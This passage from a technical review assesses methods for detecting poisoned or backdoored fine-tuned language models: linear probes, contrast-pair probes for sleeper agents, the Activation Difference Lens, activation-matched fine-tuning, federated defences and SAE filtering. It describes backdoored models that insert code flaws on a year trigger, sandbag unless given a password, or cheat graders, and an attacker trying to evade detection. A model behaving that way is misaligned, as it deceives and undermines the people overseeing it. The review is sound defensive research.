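| One matched control | Three pairs from new seeds | 0.158, 0.128, 0.489 | not given |
| Matched controls from four seeds | The pair from a fifth seed | 0.762–1.000 | 0–65.5% |

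The matched control solves the problem within one pair. With an unfamiliar benign recipe, the probe still scores every sandbagging example above every benign one, so the AUC is perfect. But it flags a quarter of the benign examples, because the new recipe pushes their scores past the fixed threshold of 0.5. When Soopal and colleagues repeated this test with probes trained on three other seeds, the probes flagged 99.5%, 52.5% and 25.5% of the benign examples, and one AUC fell to 0.203.

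On new seeds, the probe did worse than chance. Its AUC of 0.158 means that it usually scored the benign adapter above the sandbagging one. We would expect this if training runs differ along some direction for reasons unrelated to the poison. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the poison causes a shift of 2, but chance moves the first sandbagging adapter by +3 along that direction and its benign twin by −3. A probe trained on this pair relies mostly on the chance difference of 6. If chance moves the next pair the other way, the probe ranks the two adapters in the wrong order. Soopal and colleagues did not trace the cause, but this explanation fits their results.

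Using hundreds of prompts does not help much. Two hundred prompts run through one pair of adapters give 400 activations but only one comparison between a poisoned training run and a benign one. The auditor needs more training runs to average out chance differences between runs.

Soopal and colleagues tried this with five pairs, holding out each pair in turn for testing and training on the other four. They decided in advance that the probe would succeed if it reached an AUC of at least 0.9 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on at least four of the five held-out runs. It met both thresholds on one run. With negatives from all three benign recipes, it met them on two. When they left the conditional-format recipe out of training and then tested on it, the probe again met them on one run and flagged up to 89.5% of the benign examples.

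One of the five sandbagging adapters had not learned to sandbag properly, and the marker lowered its accuracy by only 4 points. A good probe might reasonably fail on that run, though success on the other four would have been enough to pass. That adapter also supplied positive examples for training the probe in the other four tests, so some of the training labels were misleading.

The experiment is small in other ways. The tests across runs used one model of 3 billion parameters, mostly in compressed 4-bit form, and each held-out result is a single estimate without error bars. They covered only one kind of planted behaviour, sandbagging on mathematics problems. A repeat on a Llama model also gave an AUC of 1.000 against the base model, but there was no matched benign Llama adapter to test the probe on. A probe trained on fifty pairs might also succeed where one trained on four failed. Still,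 if a probe met the standard on 90% of new runs and the runs were independent, it would pass on at most one of five less than once in a thousand attempts. The runs are not quite independent, since the probes share training data. The result seems strong enough to reject this probe, and to distrust any near-perfect AUC measured only against the base model.

### Contrast-pair probes

The most impressive favourable result comes from an older study, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers examined models they had trained to hide a dangerous behaviour. One of these "sleeper agents" wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. They called the switch to bad behaviour "defection".

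Their probe needs no examples of the trigger or of the bad behaviour. It works like this:

1. Take a question about the model's own conduct, such as whether it is a helpful AI, and write it out twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes".
2. Run both texts through the suspect and save the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the activation for the harmless answer ("yes" here) from the activation for the worrying one. With several questions, subtract the averages. Call the result v.
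4. For each prompt to be checked, save the last-token activation h before the model begins its answer, and compute v·h.
5. Treat a high value as a sign that the model is about to defect.

That single question about being helpful gave an AUC of 0.993, and similar questions also scored above 0.99. The method worked on several base models and on sleeper agents that insulted the user instead of writing bad code.

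Anthropic tried the same procedure on Claude 2 without any sleeper-agent training, and it did not separate the prompts at all, so the separation must come from the extra training. But some questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger also gave high AUCs, up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The researchers think coding prompts that cause defection differ from other coding prompts along one of the most prominent directions in the middle layers, so many different probes will pick up the difference. They caution that this prominence may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor.

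Anthropic did not test a matched benign fine-tune. Ordinary Claude 2 had no trained reaction to the year, so we cannot tell from its null result whether the probe detects dangerous switches or switches of any kind. The same prompts might separate just as sharply in a model trained to write longer code comments when the year is 2024. Soopal and colleagues' conditional-format adapter is a rough test of this possibility, though with a different type of probe. Two of the four probes they tried on it flagged its harmless output when the marker was present.

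The method also needs triggered prompts. It sorts the prompts given to one model, and the researchers could compute an AUC because they knew which prompts would cause defection. The company in the opening case has only clean inputs, so it would get low values from a backdoored model and probably from a benign one too. A contrast-pair probe is better suited to monitoring a deployed model, where a real trigger might eventually appear and produce an unusually high value.

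A later attempt to reuse the method worked much less well. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built a similar probe from 50 generated yes/no questions and tested it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Two versions of the probe scored AUCs of 0.396 to 0.672 and 0.528 to 0.739 at separating triggered from clean prompts. Their test was harder, because Anthropic fitted and tested each probe on the same model, while Mahmoud and colleagues applied a fixed probe to unseen backdoors. The backdoors were also more varied, including refusing harmless requests and misjudging the sentiment of a text. The low scores suggest that the 2024 result depended on the particular models, but because the test was harder, they do not refute it.

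Other results concern deception probes in general. Soopal and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a sandbagging probe's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.57 on models that never stated their intention in text. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found that deception probes largely failed to detect a model trained to believe in its harmful aim.

### Activations and behaviour at several doses

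A probe would be most valuable if it could detect poison before behavioural tests do. One exploratory experiment suggests that activations might allow this, although it measured distances and did not train a classifier. The experiment fine-tuned adapters for two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on medical advice of which 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100% was bad. It used cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) to compare each adapter's layer 12 activations with those of an adapter trained only on good advice.

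At a contamination rate of 5%, the distance was already 28% of its value at full poisoning, and at 10% it was 45%. Judge models that read the adapters' answers to open-ended questions flagged a meaningful share only at 100% contamination. Prompts tuned to bring out bad answers lowered that threshold to 50%.

The comparison with an adapter trained on good advice is a strength because it removes much of the effect that any medical fine-tuning would have. But it lacks a measurement of the distance between two adapters trained on good advice with different seeds. Cosine distance can't be negative, so chance differences between runs don't cancel out, and even a contamination rate of zero would give some positive distance. If two benign adapters were typically 25% as far apart as the benign and fully poisoned ones, a reading of 28% would be very little evidence of poisoning.

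The shape of the curve is consistent with both readings. For small angles, cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle, so 28% of the distance corresponds to about 53% of the angle. A twentieth of the poison could produce half of the effect, since poisoned examples can cause more than their share of the change. But we would see the same curve if most of the distance at low doses were due to chance. A few extra benign adapters would have settled the question. Without them, the experiment does not show that activations reveal a 5% dose of poison.

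### Choosing the reference

All these results depend on what the researchers compared the suspect with. An auditor has four main options.

| Reference | What the auditor needs | What could cause a large difference |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The public model | Any fine-tuning |
| Matched benign control | The suspect's recipe and prompts, or a good guess at them | Poison, or chance differences between two runs |
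| Population of benign fine-tunes | Many models, trained or collected | Poison, or a subject or recipe missing from the population |
| Other participants' updates | The coordinator's position in federated training | Poison, or honest but unusual data |

The auditor can still use the base model to compute Δh by subtracting its activations from those of the suspect model and every benign model, and can then compare the differences. But it is a mistake to treat the base model as an example of a clean fine-tune.

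To build a matched control, the company in the opening case would have to guess the contractor's recipe. It knows what job the model was meant to do, and it can ask the contractor for the settings, though a dishonest contractor may lie. The 25.5% of benign examples flagged under an unfamiliar recipe gives some idea of how much error a wrong guess could cause.

With a population of benign models, the company can vary the data, settings and seed instead of relying on one guess. If the suspect were also benign and came from the same population as N others, it would have a 1 in N + 1 chance of getting the highest score. Nineteen benign models therefore allow a false-positive rate of 5%, and 99 allow 1%. Training that many can be quick if the models are small. Soopal and colleagues took less than four minutes to train each adapter, so 99 would take under seven hours. These false-positive rates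 don't hold if the suspect differs from the population in some innocent way, for instance if it was trained on legal documents and none of the others were.

In federated training, the coordinator receives updates from many participants, so it already has a population to compare. *FedLNS* (2026) measures how much each participant's training changed the layer-normalisation parameters, a small set of weights that rescale activations throughout the model. If the participants fall into two groups, the method keeps the group that changed less. The paper acknowledges that benign updates vary a lot and can hide malicious ones. *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (2025) raises the more basic objection that comparing updates by distance or cosine similarity assumes malicious ones look different, when an attacker can make them look ordinary.

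Experiments suggest that comparing participants' updates with one another can fail even against simple attacks. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1-8B with ten simulated participants. The model scored 90.8 out of 100 on a pattern-matching safety test when all ten were honest, but 51.7 when three were malicious and the updates were simply averaged. With seven established methods for resisting bad updates, most of which rely on such comparisons, it scored between 51.5 and 61.7.

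Tao and colleagues did much better with a logistic-regression probe trained beforehand on labelled benign and malicious updates. The probe uses weight changes from the first layer's LoRA adapters instead of activations, and the three defences built on it scored between 84.4 and 91.9. But the benign updates came from records of real chatbot conversations and the malicious ones from separate collections of harmful material, so the probe might have learned to tell the datasets apart. A suitable control would be an honest participant who trains on the same harmful requests with refusals as the answers.

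The probe has limits similar to those of Soopal and colleagues' matched probes. It requires participants to start their adapters from the same seed as the probe's training data, may transfer poorly to other base models, and becomes less precise in later rounds as the shared model changes.

### Testing a detector before relying on it

Before scoring the suspect model, the auditor should test the detector on models whose training history is known. The auditor can make these by planting backdoors in a few copies of the base model and fine-tuning other copies on benign data. The company in the opening case can do this without knowing the suspect's trigger, because it chooses the triggers for its own test models.

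Each detector should then score four combinations: poisoned and benign models (P and B), each with the trigger in the prompt and without it (T and 0). If s is the average score, the effect specific to the backdoor is

[s(P,T) − s(P,0)] − [s(B,T) − s(B,0)]

The subtraction inside each bracket removes whatever fine-tuning does to all prompts, and subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of the trigger's own words. Suppose a detector gives the poisoned model 0.98 with the trigger and 0.97 without it, and the benign model 0.97 and 0.96. The result is zero, so the high scores come from fine-tuning. If the poisoned model scores 0.90 and 0.10 and the benign model scores 0.85 and 0.10, the result is only 0.05, and the detector is mostly reacting to a strange phrase. If the benign model instead scores 0.15 and 0.10, the result is 0.75, which is what a backdoor detector should produce.

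An auditor who will have only clean inputs needs a different comparison, s(P,0) − s(B,0), which shows whether poisoned models score higher without a trigger. The same comparison applies to broad poison. A detector can do well on the four-way test and still fail this comparison.

The trigger also has to work in the setting where the detector is scored. The accuracy of Soopal and colleagues' eight extra adapters fell by 40.0 to 84.5 points when the system prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a particular answer format, but changed little under the shorter prompt used for the detectors. Without a check of accuracy under the shorter prompt, the other detectors' low scores would have looked like failures to catch active sandbagging.

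Even a large effect that seems specific to backdoors may come from a harmless conditional behaviour, so the benign models should include one with such a behaviour, such as changing format when a certain phrase appears. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses a control that takes less work. It gives every suspect model the same pool of prompts, so a prompt that involves one model's trigger serves as a control for the others. This can show that a reaction is specific to one model, but not how often the method would flag a model with no backdoor.

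The auditor should hold out whole training runs, with all their prompts, and preferably whole recipes. The auditor should set the threshold using benign models from the training portion. If the auditor adjusts it after looking at the held-out runs, the false-positive rate on those runs no longer estimates the rate for a new model.

The standard for success should also be fixed beforehand and cover both the AUC and the false-positive rate, since a probe can have a perfect AUC and still flag a quarter of the benign examples. Soopal and colleagues' rule is a reasonable starting point, but five held-out runs are too few for an important decision. A probe with a 50% chance of meeting the standard on any new run would still meet it in at least four of five runs about 19% of the time.

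## Comparing activations on ordinary prompts

Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone must first build or collect poisoned and benign models. Two recent methods need neither labels nor the trigger. They compare the suspect model with a clean one on ordinary text, so the company in the opening case could start the day it received the suspect model. The Activation Difference Lens turns the average Δh into words and sample texts that give clues about the training data. Activation-matched fine-tuning ranks prompts by how much the suspect model's activations differ from those of a specially trained clean model.

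### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder and colleagues introduced the lens in October 2025, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They found that after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, a model's activations lean towards that subject even on unrelated text. The method works as follows:

1. Run 10,000 unrelated texts through the base model and the suspect, and save the residual stream in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
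2. At each token position j, average the difference over all N texts: d_j = (1/N) Σ [h_j(suspect) − h_j(base)].
3. Decode each d_j into a list of words.
4. Steer the suspect by adding a multiple of d_j to its activations at every token while it answers 20 everyday requests: h ← h + α·d_j.
5. Give the words and the steered answers to an auditing agent, a language model that must work out what the fine-tuning was for.

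There are two ways to do the decoding. The logit lens treats d_j as if it were the model's final activation and applies the last step of the model to it:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(d_j))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling, W_U is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The other decoder, Patchscope, gave better results. It uses a prompt that repeats several words in pairs ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. The auditor replaces the middle-layer activation at the question mark with λ·d_j, and the model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the vector represents. Minder and colleagues used three such prompts and kept only the words that appeared for all three, since some words can come from the prompt rather than the vector.

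Both λ and α need tuning. A grader model picked the λ that gave the largest coherent set of words, and another searched for the largest α at which the steered text still made sense.

One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its decoded words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced one featuring a cozy cat coffee.

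### How much the lens helps an auditor

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong tips for baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and showed emergent misalignment. Six played a game in which they hid a secret word and gave hints. The last was the cat model.

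The auditing agent was GPT-5. A grader that was given the true purpose of the fine-tuning scored the agent's description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad subject, and a score of 4 or more required specific details. For comparison, other agents received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and could send prompts to both models.

| Agent's information | Prompts it could send | Marked 2 or higher | Marked 4 or higher |
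|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These figures are the basis for the claim that the lens makes an agent more than twice as good at finding the broad objective and over 30 times as good at finding details. The lens clearly helps, but "30 times" is an unstable estimate of how much because it divides by 1%. That 1% can't be a simple count of models, since one model in 33 would already be 3%. In a single run with a weaker agent, the shares marked 4 or higher were 60% with the lens and 6% without it, a ratio of ten.

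A mark of 2 is also a low standard for detecting poison, because an agent could earn it on the bad-medical-advice model by saying that the training was about medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. Using only the lens results, the agent reliably recognised misaligned training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

The auditor doesn't need the exact model the fine-tuning started from. For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues measured Δh against the original pretrained model instead of its chat version, so Δh also included everything the chat training had changed. The agent's scores were not significantly different. The trace appeared with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and was slightly stronger with full fine-tuning.

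### Why narrow training leaves a trace

If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by favouring cake-related text in every context, since no training example counts against this. The simplest way to do this may be a nearly constant shift in the activations, which then appears on any text.

Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by undoing the shift. They ran the base model and the suspect on the same text and replaced the suspect's activation along d with the base model's:

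h′ = P·h(base) + (I − P)·h(suspect), where P = d·dᵀ / ‖d‖²

P keeps the part of a vector that lies along d, and I − P keeps the rest. If the shift helps the model predict its training data, removing it should raise the loss on that data, and it did in all three models the researchers tested. On ordinary web text, removing the shift lowered the loss in two of the three, so the shift had been hurting those models there. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on web text, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions hurt it by a similar amount. The researchers suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training set that don't hold elsewhere.

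### Mixing in ordinary data

If this explanation is right, the trace should weaken when the training data also covers other subjects. This matters for poisoning because an attacker usually adds a little poison to a lot of other data. Minder and colleagues kept the number of false-fact documents at 40,000 and added increasing amounts of web text.

Adding only 4,000 web texts, which lowers the share of false-fact documents to 91%, weakened the trace considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline level, though that model also learned the false facts less well. With equal amounts of web text and false-fact documents, no agent averaged a mark above 2. With twice as much web text, steering hardly made the models' answers more similar to the false-fact documents.

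Even the most diluted mixture was one-third false-fact documents, whereas many poisoning attacks use a few percent or less. If the trend continues, the lens would not reveal such a small share. The comparison is imperfect because a contractor's other data would rarely be random web text. If 98% of the fine-tuning data were replies to customer complaints, the lens might well show a clear trace of customer complaints rather than of the poison.

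When the researchers retrained the misaligned models with general chat data added, the trace shrank, but the misalignment persisted, falling only slightly for some subjects. A model with a weaker trace is therefore not necessarily safer. Agents with the lens still scored higher than agents with 50 prompts, so some of the signal survived.

A backdoor that doesn't activate on clean inputs is even harder to detect with the lens, because it adds little to the average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests the lens on backdoored models.

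### Harmless training leaves traces too

The lens shows what the fine-tuning was about, whether or not it was harmful. The lens also worked on the cat model and the six word-game models, which had learned nothing dangerous.

Minder and colleagues also examined three harmless models that other researchers had adapted to interpret medical, food and satellite images. These models' training data was more varied, and the trace was much fainter. An agent with only the lens results still described them better than an agent with 50 prompts. Comparing pretrained models with their chat versions revealed almost nothing except at one token position in Qwen3 1.7B, which gave seven Chinese phrases of doubtful relevance. The strength of the trace therefore seems to depend on how narrow the training data was, and many honest fine-tuning jobs are narrow.

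An auditor can still compare the trace with the job the company ordered. If the company ordered a customer-service model and the decoded words are about share trading, the auditor has reason to question the contractor. This check fails when the poisoned data is about the same subject as the job. A model trained on sound medical advice would presumably produce medical words, as one trained on bad medical advice does, but the 33 models include no such matched benign control.

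The steered answers may be more informative in that case. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the decoded words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", which a careful adviser would also use. But when the researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke, it responded with advice to triple the risk. We would not expect that from a model trained on careful advice, though only a matched control could confirm this.

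Many studies of hidden behaviour use narrowly trained models as test cases. Minder and colleagues also warn that these may be much easier to detect than models with more varied training. A detector's success on narrowly trained models could come from the same overfitting.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Because the lens averages over many texts, it finds only changes that affect most of them. The method that Haselhorst, Flek and Mai propose in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looks instead for individual prompts on which a trained copy still differs from the suspect:

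1. Take a public model that is assumed to be clean, preferably the suspect's base model, and about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. Adjust the clean model's weights θ to minimise the average squared gap between the two models' activations, summed over layers: (1/N) Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l(copy, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖².
3. Score each new prompt by the gap that remains at its last token: s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(copy, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖.
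4. Average the scores within groups of similar prompts, rank the groups, and read the ones at the top.

An alternative score adds up the cosine distances between the two models' activations, ignoring the activations' lengths. In practice, the training also divides each layer's squared gap by the squared length of the suspect model's activation, because activations grow in later layers, which would otherwise dominate the total. The suspect model does not need to generate an answer.

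Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the copy should fail on both the trigger and prompts that resemble it. The suspect has to distinguish these prompts from the trigger to avoid misfiring, and the copy has not learned to do this.

One of the backdoors makes a Qwen model quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushes about Harry Potter. Prompts that only mention Harry Potter do not trigger the backdoor, but their average score was 6.06 standard deviations above the mean of all the groups. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74 standard deviations above that mean.

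The test used 518 groups, and their scores roughly followed a bell curve. By chance, one or two of the 518 scores would exceed 2.74, and the highest would typically be about 3. The score of 6.06 is therefore evidence that something unusual happens on Harry Potter prompts, while 2.74 would probably not have attracted an auditor's attention. Haselhorst and colleagues often point out that a group is in the top 5%, but for any suspect, poisoned or not, 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5%.

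### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

Claude Opus 4.7 was instructed to cover ordinary requests broadly when it wrote the 518 groups of ten prompts. The researchers specified a few more groups because those groups were close to the triggers. Claude then rated each group's relevance to each hidden behaviour from 0 to 10.

To measure how well a ranking put the relevant groups first, the researchers used normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It adds up the relevance of every group, with less weight for groups further down:

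DCG = Σ_k relevance_k / log₂(k + 1)

where k is the group's rank. Dividing by the highest possible total gives nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, ranking it first gives 1 and ranking it tenth gives 0.29. A random order gives about 0.14 on average.

The twelve suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from several model families. The table covers six of them, scored by distance.

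| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 reward hacker | Cheats the automatic grader on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2 sandbagger | Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | Obeys harmful requests that end with a secret string | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Harry Potter backdoor | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 0.48 | 0.18 |
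| Sleeper agent | Repeats a hateful sentence after a deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek 7B | May censor political topics sensitive in China | 0.21 | 0.16 |

With the cosine score, the Harry Potter backdoor rose to 0.78 and Trojan 5 fell to 0.80.

The method was more useful than the sleeper agent's low score suggests. Phrases about deployment ranked first, and although none of them triggered the backdoor, they would have given an auditor who read the top of the list an excellent clue. Only two groups were relevant, so for the score to be low, the other must have ranked far down.

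Trojan 5 has the opposite problem. Its trigger is an arbitrary string that ordinary prompts don't resemble, so the method could not have led an auditor to it. The highest-ranked prompts were requests for help with threats, cyberattacks and explosives. But the clean model was the Llama 2 chat model, which shares a base with Trojan 5 and had separate safety training. Models with separate safety training will handle harmful requests differently even if nobody has tampered with them. Haselhorst and colleagues consider the effect too concentrated for that to be the whole explanation, but they concede that they have no formal procedure for telling tampering from harmless differences. Benign fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a model nobody has tampered with might produce a similar ranking.

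The choice of clean model also affects nDCG, which fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48 when the researchers audited two Qwen backdoors with a copy that started from a Llama model. The company in the opening case can avoid this drop because it has the base model.

The hand-placed groups may also have made the task too easy, a concern that a small experiment partly addresses. The researchers had the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts without a prompt and scored those instead. Only one text was about Harry Potter, and it ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

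In a test on one backdoor, an attacker who knew about the method did not easily evade it. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, the "Harry Potter" group fell as low as 86th of the 518 groups, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% of its triggers.

### Would a harmless speciality produce the same gap?

Suppose a contractor honestly trained a model to review shipping contracts. WildChat probably contains few prompts about them, so the copy would have little chance to learn what the suspect model learned about them. Prompts about contracts might then rank highest, and an auditor could mistake the training the company ordered for a backdoor. A large gap shows only that the suspect model does something the copy did not learn.

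The paper's twelve suspects do not include a clean specialist, which would test this directly. The OLMo model comes closest to showing the problem. Its developers had trained it almost exclusively on automatically graded tasks, and the top group consisted of prompts that disclose how an answer will be graded. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a hidden habit of cheating from the effect of training on such tasks, so the perfect score of 1.00 is weak evidence for their interpretation. The Gemma result raises a similar doubt. The group that stood out was ordinary multiple-choice questions, and an adapter trained to answer them honestly might have stood out there too.

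Two comparisons in the appendices are close to clean controls. One compares a pretrained Llama 2 model with its chat version. Prompts on political topics sensitive in China scored below average there, whereas they scored highest in the same comparison for Qwen2.5. Ordinary chat training evidently does not always make that subject stand out. But this result covers only one group of prompts, so another subject might still stand out in a harmless model.

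The other comparison uses the shared pool of prompts, where the groups relevant to one suspect serve as controls for the others. Each suspect's ranking did well on its own groups and mostly no better than chance on the rest, apart from some overlap among models that had learned to accept harmful requests. This can't rule out the harmless explanation, because a model trained on contracts would also have its own characteristic subject.

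The best evidence against the harmless explanation comes from the training data for the four Qwen backdoors. About 5% of the examples contained the trigger, another 5% were near misses with ordinary answers, and the other 90% were general instructions. In effect, the near misses gave each poisoned model a small harmless speciality. New near-miss prompts scored between 0.5 and 3.7 standard deviations above normal by cosine distance, while prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 204. So harmless training on a subject does not, by itself, create as large a gap as a working trigger.

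This reassurance is limited in two ways. First, the near misses had ordinary answers, while a contractor's training would probably also change the form and content of the answers. Second, an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will mostly see prompts close to it, which score much lower. For example, one of the Qwen backdoors makes the model argue for redistributing wealth when a user both claims a federal job and asks for a policy position. The groups that pointed to the two halves of this trigger scored about 3, which is no higher than harmless near misses can score and about as high as the top scores would be by chance.

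The timing of the signal also fits either explanation. During backdoor training, the related prompts entered the top 5% within a few dozen steps, while the backdoor still activated on many prompts without the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues present this as early detection, but we would see the same pattern if the gap reflected unusual training on a subject before any reliable backdoor existed.

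An auditor could reduce false alarms by adding prompts from the declared job to the 10,000 used for matching. The copy would then learn to review shipping contracts too, and the gap on those prompts should shrink. But the copy would also learn any poison that acts on them. If the contractor had poisoned the model's handling of all shipping contracts, the extra prompts would hide the poison. Broad poison with no trigger escapes detection even without the extra prompts, because the copy already learns it from the ordinary ones.

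## Filtering the activation difference through a sparse autoencoder

The Activation Difference Lens and activation-matched fine-tuning both use the whole of Δh, most of which usually comes from the suspect's ordinary training. An auditor could instead split Δh into recognisable parts, for example with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), then discard the parts that any fine-tuning changes and score the rest. Parekh takes this approach in CANARY and reports an AUC of 1.000 when only 1% of the training examples are poisoned. Checks cast doubt on that result, but the approach may still be useful.

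### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on activations collected from a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary that has many more features than the activation has entries. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a common type called a TopK SAE, which works in three steps:

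1. Encode: give every feature a score, a = W_enc·(h − b_dec) + b_enc.
2. Select: keep the k highest scores and set the others to zero. Call the result z.
3. Decode: multiply each remaining feature's direction by its score and add them up, ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and the two b vectors are learned biases. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The residual, h − ĥ, is the part of h that the SAE fails to reproduce. Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on 2 billion tokens of text, with k = 100. Some other SAEs keep every score above a learned threshold instead of a fixed number k.

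Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in something, such as Python code or apologies. Nobody chooses these specialities in advance, so researchers name a feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do it.

Suppose a tiny dictionary has four features at right angles to one another: medical vocabulary, polite tone, bulleted lists and dangerous advice. The biases are zero and k = 2. If an activation scores 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 on these features, the SAE keeps the 5 and the 2. Its reconstruction then accounts for 29 of the activation's 29.26 units of squared length, and the residual contains the lists and the dangerous advice. (In a real dictionary the features cannot all be at right angles, because there are more of them than dimensions, so they partly overlap.)

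### What benign training does to features

A detector based on features has to distinguish poison from the changes that benign training makes, which can be large. In Chopra's model trained on sentence pairs, the late-layer similarity of the features fell to 0.740 after the first 400 of the 2,000 examples and ended at 0.557. Even a short, benign fine-tuning job may therefore change the features considerably.

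The size of the dictionary also affects which features seem to have changed. Chopra listed the features that switched most often at layer 22 after training on tool calls. The share of odd, unrelated features in the list was 42.5% with a dictionary of about 16,000 features and 12% with one of about 262,000. An auditor who used these lists to infer the training data could reach different conclusions about the same model.

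Galichin and colleagues studied a much larger change, the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, in six pairs of models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. SAEs trained on the pretrained models still reconstructed the chat models' activations, but about 7 to 9% less well. On the roughly 13 to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most (a cosine similarity below 0.9), the active features were often different ones. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, the two models shared 18 to 67. The overlap is probably higher on other tokens, since these were selected because the activations differed.

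They call this "feature drift" and argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active, rather than creating new ones. Their main example is refusal. For both the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. Only five were on both lists. When they rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction from the chat list and removed it from the model, the share of safe responses fell from 100% to about 10%. A direction rebuilt from the pretrained model's list lowered it only to about 70%, so the features that changed do help produce refusals.

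This is a problem for an auditor because the training in this example made the model safer. A rule that flagged any suspect model whose harm-related features had changed would also flag a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests.

LoRA adapters can also change activations greatly without visibly changing the model's outputs. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained four adapters for Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 ordinary instructions, with ranks from 4 to 32. For the rank-4 adapter, the average length of Δh grew from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38, yet the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts. So if activations change before outputs do, that alone is not a sign of poisoning.

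### How CANARY scores a suspect

CANARY tries to remove this ordinary drift before measuring anything. As Parekh describes it, the auditor does the following:

1. Train an SAE on the base model's activations at a middle layer. One SAE serves for every suspect built on that base model.
2. Run 10 to 30 prompts from the suspect's subject area through the base model and the suspect, and subtract the last-token activations to get Δh for each prompt.
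3. Encode Δh with the SAE.
4. Set the "style" features to zero. To find them, amplify the difference between the two models and pick the features whose activity falls most. In Parekh's models these were features for formatting, punctuation and tone that are active on most text.
5. Decode the remaining features and take the squared length: S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh)))‖².
6. Compare the scores with those of a benign model fine-tuned from the same base.

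The four-feature dictionary shows why this could work. Suppose benign training changes the four features by 0.3, 2, 0.4 and 0, and poisoned training changes them by 0.3, 2, 0.4 and 1. The squared lengths of the two Δh vectors are 4.25 and 5.25, a gap that random variation between training runs could easily hide. With k = 2, the SAE keeps tone and lists for the benign model, and tone and dangerous advice for the poisoned one. Once the auditor removes tone and lists, the benign model scores 0 and the poisoned model scores 1.

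The example also shows how the filter can fail. If the poison had changed the dangerous-advice feature by only 0.35, the selection step would have dropped that feature and kept the one for lists, and both models would have scored 0.

Parekh tested CANARY on four models with roughly 0.5 to 2 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B. The poison was harmful medical advice, mixed with benign medical examples. Training settings stayed the same at every contamination rate, so the clean reference is close to a matched benign control, which many other studies lack.

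| Model | What the added data or attack was | Contamination rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Harmful medical advice | 1–20% | 1.000 |
| Qwen | Benign legal persona | Same range | About 0.5 |
| Qwen | Random tokens | Same range | About 0.5 |
| Qwen | Harmful advice in careful clinical language | 2–15% | 1.000 |
| Qwen | Harmful advice, with noise added to the weight updates | 2–15% | 0.953–0.980 |
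| Qwen | Harmful advice, trained as a rank-4 LoRA adapter | 2–15% | 0.815–0.862 |
| SmolLM2 | Harmful medical advice | 5% | About 0.82 |
| Gemma | Harmful medical advice | 10% | 1.000 |

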